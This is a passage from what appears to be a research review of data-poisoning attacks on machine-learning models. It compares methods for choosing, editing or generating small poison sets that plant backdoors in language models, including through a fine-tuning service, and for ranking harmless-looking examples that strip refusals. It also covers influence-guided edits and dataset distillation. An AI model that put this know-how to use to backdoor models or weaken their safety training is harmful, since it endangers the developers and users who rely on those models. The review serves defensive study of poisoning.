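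Some results suggest that variety among the poisoned examples matters more than the influence of each one. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Matters*, poisoned 20 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Random selection gave a success rate of 81%, influence-based selection 86%, and a method that spread the poison across different kinds of image 98%. Over six combinations of dataset and attack, the averages were 83%, 89% and 96%. Spreading the poison was also far faster, because it didn't require estimating influence. These gains came with very little poison, whereas *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* (2023) had reported that selection hardly helps when the attacker poisons extremely few examples, since they can't implant the backdoor whichever ones are picked. Both findings can be true if selection matters most just above the amount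 of poison at which the attack starts to work.

The evidence on variety is mixed for language models. Muhamed and colleagues penalised similarity between examples when selecting with TRAK. In the larger experiment, the penalty raised the refusal backdoor's success rate from 3–6% to as much as 76%, close to the learned predictor's 80%. For the command backdoor, the best result was 49%, against the predictor's 69%. These results come from the best of many settings, so an attacker who had to fix the penalty in advance would probably do worse. Selecting for variety alone did worse than TRAK alone on the refusal backdoor. Pathmanathan and colleagues gained nothing by spreading their selected pairs across topics.

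### Higher scores, weaker attacks

When Muhamed and colleagues expanded the pool for SmolLM-360M from 900 candidates to 50,000, the sets that TRAK picked had higher scores, but their success rate fell from 36% to 16%. The best random set stayed at about 44% with either pool, so the new candidates were no worse overall. A larger pool should help an attacker, since it contains every set in the smaller pool, and the learned predictor did improve, from 60% to 68%.

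This is an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. Every score contains some error, and the examples that the method overrates most collect at the top of a long list. But ordinary random error would usually shrink the gain from a larger pool without turning it into a loss, so a fall of 20 points suggests that the highest-scoring examples share a fault. They may be redundant, or a few unusual examples may have extreme gradients but little real effect.

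Editing the text of an example to raise its TRAK score had similarly uneven results. The edits roughly doubled the score for all three backdoors. The success rate rose from 38% to 69% for the refusal backdoor but stayed between 9% and 13% for the other two. The edited text often became gibberish.

The learned predictor has the same weakness. When the researchers searched too hard for sets that it rated highly, the ratings rose but the actual success rate sometimes fell below 10%. The predictor worked well mainly because they used it to draw up a shortlist, then chose from the shortlist by running real trials. An attacker who can't run trials lacks that safeguard, which is one reason a provider might limit trials. The researchers estimate that 1,500 trials of the smaller experiment cost only $75 to $150 in hardware.

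### Other models and query-only access

Muhamed and colleagues tested whether sets selected for one model also work on others. They tried ten sets that the learned predictor had selected for Llama-3-8B, and ten random sets, on nine other models. On each model, they compared the best selected set with the best random set by how probable each made the attacker's answer. The selected set did better on six of the nine models for refusal, four for command and six for compliance.

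That is 16 wins out of 27, where chance would give 13 or 14, and several of the differences were tiny. Muhamed and colleagues read the result as partial transfer, which seems a little optimistic. Picking the best of ten sets for each model also assumes that the attacker can test the sets on that model.

They tested transfer of attribution rankings more thoroughly by computing TRAK on ten models and trying the poison set chosen from each model's ranking on all ten. No model's own ranking gave the strongest set for that model on any of the three backdoors. The researchers conclude that influence is specific to each model and doesn't transfer. But if that were true and TRAK measured influence well, each model's own ranking should have worked best for it. If all ten rankings were equally good for every model, there would be about a 4% chance that a model's own ranking came first in none of the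 30 comparisons (ten models and three backdoors). The result therefore suggests that access to the target gave TRAK no advantage, perhaps because its errors were so large.

Other evidence on transfer is mixed. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the most influential 0.5% of pairs overlapped by 22% between Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, but hardly at all between either model and Llama 2 7B. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) cites work by Khaddaj and colleagues in which training data tended to affect small and large models in similar ways. In the LESS experiments, a smaller model's rankings helped larger models, but individual errors could average out over thousands of examples, whereas one bad choice can ruin an attack that uses only two or four.

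An attacker with query-only access can skip attribution. Muhamed and colleagues planted a refusal backdoor in Kimi-K2.5 through a fine-tuning service, using two poisoned examples among 202. Random sets succeeded 16% of the time on average, and the best of 200 reached 46%. A set chosen with the learned predictor, which had the same 200 trials to learn from, reached 72%. That figure is slightly inflated because the set was the best of ten further sets, chosen by their results on the final test questions. It also varied by about seven points between repeats. The lead over random search is too large to be explained by the selection or the variation. Muhamed and colleagues did not test whether a TRAK ranking from a proxy model would have helped.

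The benefit varied by task. For a model that turns requests into computer commands, the learned predictor reached 67%, compared with 47% for the best random set and 28% for TRAK, which had only ten trials. For a shopping agent, random pairs of poisoned examples worked 8.5% of the time on average. The best of 750 random pairs reached 84% and the predictor's choice reached 91%, so most of the improvement came from running many trials rather than from predicting their results.

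### What weakens a selected set

Muhamed and colleagues also doubled the amount of clean data without changing the poison sets. The success rate fell to zero for all three backdoors, both for the learned predictor's sets and for those chosen by attribution.

This looks inconsistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters far more than the amount of clean data. The training procedure probably explains much of the difference. Muhamed and colleagues' main experiments used every example in every training step to make the results repeatable, so doubling the clean data roughly halved the poison's weight in each step. Most developers instead train on small random batches, where a poisoned example carries a large share of the weight in the few steps that include it. With small batches and doubled clean data, the attack still partly worked, and individual runs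 reached 71%. The experiments also used about the smallest poison sets that worked, so even a modest change could make them fail.

With small batches, the learned predictor's sets still beat the attribution sets on average for every backdoor, with either amount of clean data. But the results varied widely between five repeats of the same training run, so an attacker who gets only one chance to plant a set could easily lose the benefit of choosing it well.

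The poisoned answers in these sets were fixed refusals, destructive commands or offers to help with harmful requests. Muhamed and colleagues optimised the sets only for attack success and did not test them against data filters or other active defences. They leave selecting sets that must also be stealthy to future work.

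## Can harmless-looking examples be ranked by how much they weaken safety training?

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. Further fine-tuning can weaken these refusals even if the data contains nothing harmful and nobody has tampered with it. After training on its 10,000 plant questions, the garden centre's assistant might help with a burglary, which the original model would have refused.

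Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trace this finding to Qi and colleagues, who trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary requests and answers. Both models then gave more harmful answers. Fraser and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other small models, with five training runs for each combination of model and dataset. Compliance with harmful requests rose for every combination, but the size of the increase depended partly on chance. In the most extreme case, compliance ranged from 73% to 82% across runs that differed only in their random seed.

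If a small part of the data causes most of this damage, an attribution method might be able to find it.

### A hundred examples from ordinary datasets

In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) used keywords to remove openly harmful entries and explicit refusals from Alpaca and Dolly. They then ranked the remaining examples by their similarity to a small set of harmful requests with harmful answers. One ranking compared the model's internal activations. The other compared gradients, much as TracIn and LESS do, and favoured examples whose gradients resembled those of the harmful answers but not those of refusals of the same requests.

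They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on only the top 100 examples from each ranking, then gave it 520 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The attack success rate was the share that scored 5, which was 0% before fine-tuning. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs:

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% ± 8.6 | 8.2% ± 5.0 |
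| Top 100 by activations | 71.0% ± 2.0 | 31.8% ± 6.0 |
| Top 100 by gradients | 66.5% ± 5.5 | 53.3% ± 17.4 |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% ± 9.2 | 44.8% ± 8.2 |

Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the harmless-looking examples from Alpaca did about as much damage.

The paper's headline results, a rise from 13% to 71% on Alpaca and from 8.2% to 53.3% on Dolly, use the better ranking for each dataset. Choosing one ranking in advance would give either 71.0% on Alpaca and 31.8% on Dolly, or 66.5% on Alpaca and 53.3% on Dolly. Those are still large increases, but the gradient result on Dolly varied widely between runs.

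On average, training on a whole dataset did less damage than training on only the 100 examples ranked highest by gradients, even though the whole dataset includes them. Dilution by the other data probably explains some of the difference. The number of training passes also differed, with several through the small sets and only one through the full datasets.

### Harm at the bottom of the ranking

He and colleagues also tried a simpler gradient ranking, which measured similarity to the harmful answers and ignored the refusals. The examples it ranked lowest, which should have been the safest, gave higher success rates than those it ranked highest. On Alpaca, the bottom 100 gave a success rate of 53.1%, compared with 46.6% for the top 100. On Dolly, the bottom 100 gave 47.9% and the top 100 gave 4.9%, less than random examples.

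He et al. suspect that the simpler ranking misses some other factor. One plausible reason is that a harmful answer's gradient reflects everything about the answer, including its topic and style, not just its compliance with the request. A refusal of the same request shares some of those features, so using both as references helps isolate compliance. With the refusals included, the success rate for Alpaca's bottom 100 fell to 3.8%. Dolly's bottom 100 still gave 17.5%, twice the rate for random examples, but the results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance.

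The activation ranking had a similar problem on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its top 100 examples gave 18.3% and its bottom 100 gave 47.3%. The gradient ranking with refusals got the order right, with 53.4% for the top 100, 41.0% for random examples and 19.4% for the bottom 100. A ranking can therefore be badly wrong if the reference examples don't capture the behaviour well, even when the similarity calculation is accurate.

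### What the damaging examples had in common

The top Alpaca examples in the activation ranking were all lists. Those in the gradient ranking were more varied and included many lists and maths questions. He et al. checked whether these kinds of data were harmful in general by training on randomly chosen examples of each. One hundred lists gave a success rate of 39.4%, and 100 maths examples gave 56.3%.

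To separate format from content, they then took random examples and rewrote only the answers as lists. This raised the success rate from 13.0% to 55.5%, about three-quarters of the increase that the activation ranking achieved. Much of the ranking's effect may therefore have come from layout.

One explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. Refusals typically begin with an apology, so a model that has learned to begin with a number, as lists do, may go on to write the list even when the request is harmful.

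The effect of answer length fits this explanation. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 on random examples grouped by answer length. Answers of only a few words were especially damaging, since nearly all of the training then concerns the opening. But the resulting models also gave very short replies to harmful requests, which limited the practical harm, and their general quality fell. Length can't explain the whole effect, because many of the damaging lists were long. Guan and colleagues also ranked examples by how unusual they were for the model, correcting for length. This method found damaging sets without comparing examples to anything harmful, so similarity to harmful data is not the only useful signal.

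Fraser and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning itself weakens safety training. They kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones the model had written before fine-tuning. Training on the model's own answers did far less damage than training on the original ones. This suggests that the harm comes from pulling the model away from its usual way of answering, which unfamiliar formats would also do.

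Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Safety Offset Learning* that models lose a general habit of refusing. A safety-trained model sometimes refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, and fine-tuning it to answer them may make it more willing to answer truly dangerous requests too. Their experiments support this for data that the model initially tended to refuse. The proposal explains the 2024 result less well, because Llama-3.1-8B had few refusals to unlearn. Before fine-tuning, it refused only 2% of the requests in He and colleagues' top 100 from Alpaca. Fine-tuning might still have made refusals less likely without changing many visible answers.

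Fine-tuning on ordinary examples doesn't seem to make a model forget which requests are harmful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside a fine-tuned model as it began to answer harmful requests, and found that the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer but the signal for complying overtook it. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, training on ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0%, which would be surprising if the model had to relearn which requests are harmful.

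### Do the rankings work on newer models?

Guan et al. independently repeated the 2024 experiment on Llama 2 with a different set of harmful requests. Examples selected with the method from He et al. gave average harm scores of 3.52 out of 5 on Alpaca and 3.40 on Dolly, compared with 1.13 and 1.21 for random examples. The original result therefore seems reliable for Llama 2.

He and colleagues also trained other models on the Alpaca examples they had chosen with Llama 2. The top 100 examples from the activation ranking gave 57.0% on Llama-3-8B, compared with 25.9% for random examples, and 49.3% on Gemma-7B, compared with 34.2%. The advantage over random examples was 58 points on Llama 2, but only 31 on Llama-3-8B and 15 on Gemma-7B.

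Wang, Hu and colleagues found a much smaller effect in 2026. These are the average harm scores, from 1 to 5, on a standard set of harmful requests:

| Model | Ordinary Alpaca data | Top 100 from Alpaca | Openly harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04 | 1.20 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.13 | 1.59 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 1.04 | 4.59 |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tested whether the rankings order a whole dataset correctly. They took five groups of 1,000 examples, from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each. They did this for each ranking with three models and two datasets, making six tests per ranking. Harmful compliance fell steadily from the first group to the last in one of the six tests of He and colleagues' gradient ranking, and in none of the tests of the activation ranking. When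 they trained Qwen3-8B on Dolly, harmful compliance was 3% for the gradient ranking's top group and 39% for its middle group.

This test is demanding and doesn't directly contradict the 2024 result. A group of 1,000 examples dilutes the effect of the top 100, and a ranking could place a few extreme examples at the top without ordering the rest accurately. But even on Llama 2, the gradient ranking's top group from Alpaca gave 5% and its bottom group 6%.

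Wang, Zhang and colleagues' own ranking did better. It is based on whether training on an example would move the model's parameters more towards those of a model trained on harmful data or those of one with extra safety training. Harmful compliance fell steadily from the top-ranked group to the bottom one in 10 of 12 tests, and the average gap between those two groups was 50 percentage points. The ranking also carried over between Qwen and Llama models, and from a model with 8 billion parameters to one with 32 billion.

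A simpler method came close on the second measure. When a model trained to judge safety rated the examples, the top and bottom groups differed by 44 points on average, although the groups in between were usually out of order. This suggests that much of the risk may be detectable from the text, without gradients from the model to be fine-tuned.

### Random examples can be enough

A study by Guo and colleagues (September 2026) raises a more basic doubt about the value of ranking. They fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 100 random Alpaca examples. Harmful compliance rose from 6% to 75% for Llama and from 7% to 64% for Qwen. If random examples weaken safety training this much, choosing examples by rank can do little further damage.

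The ranking can still find milder examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, the 100 lowest-ranked examples gave 53%, compared with 76% for random examples. On two versions of the model with extra safety training, the differences were 29 and 9 points. Guo and colleagues conclude that the direction of an example's gradient affects how much damage it does, but that fine-tuning can break refusals without especially harmful gradients. Their description suggests that they used the simpler ranking, which ignores refusals, so the comparison may understate how well the better version works.

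The training also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 69% to 55% after 100 examples, a loss that a developer would probably notice. When only a small set of added parameters was trained (LoRA), the MMLU score hardly changed after 100 examples, and harmful compliance was just 2%. Compliance with LoRA rose to 45% after 5,000 examples.

In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) also found only a small effect with LoRA. They tested Llama-3.1-8B with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The jailbreaks worked 18.8% of the time on the original model and between 20.0% and 21.7% after fine-tuning on ordinary, engineering, legal or cybersecurity data. After fine-tuning on two openly harmful datasets, they worked 42.5% and 61.7% of the time.

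The general effect therefore replicates, and *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) also reports it in models that process sound. But its size depends heavily on the model and the training method, and there is only weak evidence that the 2024 rankings identify the examples that most weaken safety training in newer models.

### Diagnosis and deliberate misuse

He and colleagues were diagnosing ordinary data, and nobody had planted the examples they found. They also trained on the selected examples alone, while a poisoner usually controls only a small share of the victim's data. Their results therefore don't show what ten such examples would do among the garden centre's 10,000 pairs. Guan and colleagues did mix selected examples into ordinary data and report that some of the effect remained, so poisoning data this way may be possible.

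The damage is also easier to detect than a backdoor because it needs no trigger. The garden centre could find it by giving the assistant a standard set of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, but a business with a plant assistant may not think to run this test.

The most plausible deliberate misuse seems to be a customer uploading a dataset to a fine-tuning service to remove a model's refusals. Checking the content of the data may not stop this. Llama Guard, a model that detects harmful text, flagged none of the 100 top-ranked Alpaca examples when Wang, Hu and colleagues tested them. But the customer might not need a ranking, because random examples or a change of format can sometimes have much of the same effect.

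The provider can also protect the model in other ways. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's service, the model became less harmful. They suspect that OpenAI added safeguards during or after training, and the service's logs contained a reference to a safety evaluation.

Ranking gives an attacker little extra help with a model that anyone can download, since they can already train it on openly harmful data. Similarly, He et al. considered their work safe to publish because they tested only models that also exist in a version without safety training, so their method didn't give anyone access to new harmful abilities.

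## Can attribution guide the writing or editing of training data?

Attribution has helped researchers change training data as well as select it. Edits to training images have reliably shifted how a model classifies a chosen photo. With text, the effects have been weak or have required a large amount of altered or generated data.

Choosing examples works only if the pool contains strong ones. If it doesn't, the garden prankster could instead edit pairs that other people have written, or have a language model write new ones, and use attribution scores to judge each attempt.

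### Editing documents with influence functions

In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to guide edits to training data, rather than to trace an existing behaviour to its source. They chose a behaviour and looked for small edits to existing documents that would produce it, without adding any document that demonstrates it.

The method first scores the training documents for their influence on the desired behaviour and picks the hundred that work against it most. For each of these, it estimates how a small edit would shift the trained model's parameters and thereby change the behaviour. It then makes the edits with the largest estimated benefit. The researchers retrain the model on the edited data to check the estimates. The attacker needs white-box access to a proxy model and a representative sample of the training data.

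Rosser and colleagues used Koh and Liang's method for estimating the effect of edits, but they changed a hundred images at once instead of a few, retrained the whole network instead of its top layer, and used EK-FAC to approximate the curvature. The choice of images also mattered, since editing random images, or the ones that most supported the target, had a weaker effect.

### Results on images

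The image tests used CIFAR-10, and in each trial the researchers edited 100 of the 45,000 training images (0.2%). The 2,000 trials covered 200 test photos and all ten classes, with one photo and one target class per trial. The network's predicted probability for the target class rose in every trial, by 23 percentage points on average. The target class was the top prediction in 37% of trials, up from 10%.

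The 10% comes from the design of the test. The network's original prediction for a photo was always one of the ten classes, so one trial in ten, or 200 in total, had succeeded before anyone edited an image. The edits changed the top prediction to the target class in 547 of the other 1,800 trials, an attack success rate of about 30%.

Rosser and colleagues also compared their edits with cruder changes, using 50 trials for each method. Random noise of the same size did almost nothing, so the direction of the edits mattered. The edits also had more effect than a single copy of the test photo with the wrong label, but replacing all hundred images with mislabelled copies generally worked better than editing them. As in the earlier clean-label attacks on images, optimisation made the poison harder to recognise but did not make it more potent than the crudest alternative.

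The network trained on the original images for nine passes, and the edited images replaced them only for the tenth. The effect generally shrank when the network trained on the edited images for more of the passes. This is a serious problem for an attacker, whose edits would usually be in the data from the start. It also fits Bae and colleagues' finding that influence functions describe small adjustments to a finished model better than they describe a new training run.

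The edits transferred weakly between two network designs, and better in one direction than the other. Rosser and colleagues report that the target class often gained 20 to 50 percentage points on the other design. But they tested three photos for each pair of classes and show the best result, so a typical attempt would have done worse.

### Results on text

Infusion worked much less well on text. In one test, a small network of the kind used for language models learned Caesar ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The researchers tried to make it shift letters by a different number from the one in the prompt. Unlike a real attacker, they could adjust the lists of numbers that represent characters inside the model, so they didn't have to find actual characters with the same effect.

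In the example Rosser and colleagues describe most fully, the wrong cipher became more likely, but the model remained confident in the right one. With a 26-letter alphabet, the attack worked better for some shifts than others, in a pattern that matched how the model seemed to represent the alphabet. They conclude that the method mainly amplifies tendencies the model already has.

In the other test, which used real words, the researchers trained a model with eight million parameters on about two million children's stories, then tried to make it predict one animal where it would normally predict another. They edited 100 of the 64,000 stories used in the last 1,000 training steps, changing about a tenth of each story. Across 90 pairs of animals, the chosen animal gained more probability than the other wrong ones, but it became more likely than the correct animal at only about 0.1% of the positions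 tested.

Rosser and colleagues suggest that such edits could get past data filters because they need not resemble the target behaviour. That may be true of images, but it seems doubtful for these stories, because the edited story in their paper contains obvious nonsense that a filter for badly written text could catch. Rosser and colleagues also see no good evidence that the attack in its present form would still work after a complete pretraining run or after the later stages of training. They add that a defender has to guard against every combination, because an attacker needs only one that works.

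### Optimised text that survived a full training run

An earlier experiment suggests that optimised text can survive at least pretraining. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) wanted to help dataset owners check whether someone had trained a model on their data. They taught models a harmless secret, a random response to a random prompt, without including it in the training data. The models learned it from other text, which the researchers had optimised by gradient matching to have a similar effect to training on the secret.

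Words can't change by small amounts, so the researchers treated each position in the text as a weighted mixture of all possible tokens. A program can adjust those weights gradually and pick actual tokens at the end. The researchers then trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, using different starting parameters from those of the model used to design the text. The optimised text made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. For the largest model, the probability of such a strong match to the secret by chance was about $10^{-55}$.

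That number shows that the model had learned something about the secret, but not that it would reliably produce it, because the test counted a token as a match if it was among the model's most likely candidates, up to the top 20. Putting the secret directly into the training data was more effective. The amount of poison was also not especially small. For the largest model, 0.005% of the data is 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 tokens that Souly and colleagues needed to plant their gibberish backdoor with ordinary documents.

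Text designed on one model size also worked on others. The smallest model learned the secret better from text designed on the largest model than from text designed on a model of its own size. All the models shared a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and Bouaziz and colleagues don't know whether the text would work with a different one. The text was also gibberish, which is a bigger weakness. An ordinary quality filter classified all of it as low quality, so a developer who filtered the training data would probably have removed it.

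### Training a model to write the data

Another approach is to train a language model (the generator) to write the data. The generator writes many texts, a scoring method rates each one, and reinforcement learning makes the generator more likely to write texts like those that scored well. This approach doesn't require calculating how to change individual words, and the generator can already write fluently before this training begins.

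In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) used metagradients as the scores. They trained a target model on the generated texts, measured some property $\Phi$ of the result, and rewarded each text with the metagradient of $\Phi$ with respect to that text's weight:

$$r_i = \frac{\partial \, \Phi(\theta(w))}{\partial w_i} \quad \text{at } w = 1$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for text $i$, $w_i$ is its weight in training, and $\theta(w)$ denotes the trained parameters. One training run gives a separate reward for every text. Rewarding the generator only for the final value of $\Phi$ would give only one reward per run, so the process could take thousands of times more compute.

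The generator's only instruction was to paraphrase Wikipedia articles. The targets were harmless and deliberately odd. In one test, Thrush and colleagues wanted a small patch of GPT-2's weights to form the number 67 after training on the paraphrases. They read the picture from whether each of 42 weights had gone up or down, so about half would be right by chance. The best version came close on the first attempt and got all 42 right on a second, which used different articles. The paraphrases were mostly readable. In a larger version, the weights formed a QR code that a phone could scan.

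In other tests, the researchers rewarded texts that made the target model better at predicting German, Spanish, French or Italian. The generator began writing in the right language, although its instructions were in English and didn't mention translation. It also learned to write a particular 32-character code that it had never been shown. But when the aim was to make GPT-2's weights smaller overall, the paraphrases turned into nonsense.

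People can use the same idea to make useful training data. *Optimsyn* (2026) uses influence scores to train a model that writes guidelines, which a second model follows to produce questions and answers.

### Why simple scores did worse

Metagradients are expensive, so it matters whether a cheaper score would do. If the target model takes a single step of plain gradient descent, the reward reduces to a product of two gradients:

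$$r_i = -\eta \, \nabla_\theta \Phi^{\top} \nabla_\theta \ell_i$$

Apart from sign and scale, this is the score that TracIn uses. Generators trained with it never learned to write the code and did not reliably learn the right languages. Calculating the metagradient over more steps of plain gradient descent didn't make the picture test succeed either. When the target model used the Adam optimiser, even a one-step metagradient was enough for generators to learn the languages and the code. For the picture, Adam worked best with 96 steps.

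Thrush and colleagues point out that Adam adds terms to the metagradient that the simple product leaves out. These terms might matter because Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so the first step is about the same size whether the gradient is large or small. If the other texts in a batch give one parameter a gradient of 100, a new text that adds 1 hardly changes that step. If the other texts give a gradient of −0.5, adding 1 reverses the step. The simple product gives the new text the same credit in both cases.

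The simple score still had some use. In a longer training run, text from the generator trained with plain gradient descent lowered the target model's perplexity on Spanish passages from 204 to 54, even though the text wasn't in Spanish. Text from the Adam version lowered it to 31. Both texts also helped a related model that neither generator had been trained for.

Thrush and colleagues prove that their rewards closely approximate the ideal ones, but the proof assumes plain gradient descent and a much simpler loss than a language model's. It doesn't cover Adam, the optimizer they used to get all their best results.

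The experiments also leave most of a poisoner's questions unanswered. The target models had at most about a billion parameters. The generated text made up all or nearly all of the training data, so the results don't show what a few generated examples would do among thousands of clean ones. The QR code test took nearly 20 million paraphrases over 200 rounds, and the researchers ran it only once. They did not try to plant a backdoor or any other harmful behaviour, but they warn that attackers might use the technique to create subtle poison.

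### Rewriting the answers of influential examples

Another option is to use attribution only to choose which examples to change, and then change them without any optimisation. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on fine-tuning. They ranked 64,000 examples by their influence on abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They selected 1,600 examples (2.5%) from the top of the ranking, which should encourage abstention, or from the bottom, which should discourage it.

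The researchers took the same examples and deleted them, counted them double, or kept the questions and replaced the answers, retraining the model each time. Influence scores are supposed to predict what happens when examples are deleted or counted double, but both changes had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Giving the examples other weights didn't help.

Rewriting worked much better. This table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions after the researchers replaced the selected answers with abstentions:

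| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Selecting from the top of the ranking added about 9 points on average over random selection, and selecting from the bottom added about 10. The bottom worked better for three models and the top worked much better for Gemma, which only testing could have shown. Replacing the answers with compliant ones reduced abstention instead.

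Both ends of the ranking probably worked because both contain many questions related to unanswerability. An influence score combines how relevant an example is with whether its current answer helps or hurts. Rewriting replaces the current answer, so only relevance matters. On the smallest model, ranking by the size of the score and ignoring its sign worked about as well as the normal ranking.

However, relevance doesn't fully explain the results. Examples that Luo and colleagues selected with a probe for unanswerability worked about as well when the new answers discouraged abstention, but much less well when they encouraged it, probably because many of the original answers were already abstentions. Selecting examples with TRAK or simpler gradient scores mostly gave results closer to those of random selection. The researchers did not test the obvious alternative of having a person or a language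 model look for unanswerable questions that are answered anyway in the data.

They repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B, this time targeting refusals of harmful requests. Replacing the answers in random examples with compliant ones lowered the model's score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 84% to 63%, while doing so in the top-ranked examples lowered it to 42%. Across five such tests, using the top-ranked examples did 13 to 22 points more damage than using random ones on three tests, about the same on one and slightly less on the other. So the ranking often helped, but crudely replacing answers did much of the damage even when the examples were random.

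A ranking computed on OLMo2-1B also generally beat random selection when the researchers used it to choose which data to rewrite for the other three models. Muhamed and colleagues found no such benefit from using another model's ranking, but their poison sets were so small that individual errors matter much more.

This is a large share of the data to poison. The same share of the garden centre's data would be 250 pairs, and the smallest share Luo and colleagues tested was half as large. The new answers came from lists of stock replies that often had little to do with the questions, so anyone who read a sample of the data would probably notice them. The experiment shows that attribution can find good places to intervene, but not that it can make a small, inconspicuous poison set work.

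### Words, errors and cost

Text is hard to change gradually because it is made of separate words. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) used gradients to design poisoned text, but needed a modified search for this reason. *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching* (2025) describes finding the readable text that best matches a gradient as NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method guaranteed to find it. However, an attacker can use any text that works, even if it isn't the best match.

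The experiments suggest that this difficulty affects how the poison looks more than whether it works. Bouaziz and colleagues produced effective text that was easy to filter out, and Thrush and colleagues avoided the problem by using a generator. The cipher test also suggests that words are not the main obstacle, because the researchers could make gradual changes and still had little success. That evidence is limited, since a model that has mastered a cipher is unusually certain of its answers.

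Poor estimates look like the larger problem for methods that use little compute. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in approximating the curvature, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the fact that changes in parameters don't always bring matching changes in behaviour. More recent methods have not removed these errors. When Sindlinger and colleagues looked for the sources of facts that a model had learned from Wikipedia, only 19% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned both things the fact connected, such as a city and its country, and another 66% mentioned just one. Some of those sentences may have helped the model indirectly, but an attacker who edited them could easily be changing the wrong text.

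Metagradients are more accurate but need far more compute, so accuracy and compute are hard to separate. They also depend on details of the victim's training that an outsider rarely knows, and more compute would not change that. None of the text experiments above tested a small number of optimised examples mixed into someone else's fine-tuning data.

An attacker may also be able to change a model's behaviour without attribution tools. *Small edits, large models* (2026) studied a real campaign in which a small group of volunteers made 125 edits to Wikipedia without using gradients or attribution scores to write them. The edits measurably changed how language models behaved on the topics concerned.

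## What does dataset distillation show about small, potent training sets?

Dataset distillation creates a very small synthetic dataset that trains a model nearly as well as a large one. Like making a small, potent poison set, it involves designing data for its effect on the trained model, but the aim is a model that does its job well. If ten synthetic images can replace 60,000 real ones, perhaps ten well-designed poisoned examples could replace hundreds.

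### Ten images in place of 60,000

The idea comes from Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018), in *Dataset Distillation*. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, and looked for ten synthetic images, one per digit, that would teach a network to read all the others. Their objective measures the final performance directly:

$$\min_{\tilde{x}, \tilde{\eta}} \ \ell\big(x; \ \theta_0 - \tilde{\eta} \, \nabla_\theta \ell(\tilde{x}; \theta_0)\big)$$

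Here $x$ is the real data, $\tilde{x}$ the synthetic images, $\theta_0$ the network's starting parameters and $\tilde{\eta}$ the step size. The expression in the brackets is one training step on the synthetic images, and the loss outside measures how well the resulting network performs on the real data. The program differentiates back through the step to adjust both the pixels and the step size, so it produces a small dataset and the step size to use when training on it. Longer versions use several steps, each with its own images and step size.

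Wang and colleagues raised a network's accuracy on MNIST from 13% to 94% by training it on ten synthetic images, compared with 99% for the full dataset. But the images looked like noise and worked only on a network with one particular set of starting parameters. Networks with random starting parameters, trained on 100 images designed for them, reached 79.5% on MNIST and 36.8% on CIFAR-10, where the full dataset gives about 80%. A much simpler method, which gave each test image the label of the nearest of 100 averages of real images, reached 92.2% on MNIST.

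Wang and colleagues use a linear model with $D$ parameters, trained for one step, to explain why the initial weights matter so much. Reaching the best solution from any initial weights takes at least $D$ synthetic examples, because the step has to cancel those weights completely. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, $D$ would be 3,072. If the designer knows the initial weights, one example is enough, because its gradient can point straight from them to the solution.

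### Matching gradients and training paths

Differentiating through a long training run takes a lot of memory and computation. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching*, avoided this by comparing gradients at each stage of training:

$$\min_{\tilde{x}} \ \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0} \sum_{t} D\big(\nabla_\theta \ell(\tilde{x}; \theta_t), \ \nabla_\theta \ell(x; \theta_t)\big)$$

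$D$ is small when the synthetic and real images push the parameters in the same direction. The program adjusts the images to reduce $D$, trains the network on them for a while, and compares the gradients again. It repeats this from many random starts. *Witches' Brew* used the same kind of comparison, but matched the gradient of one mislabelled photo at one setting of the parameters.

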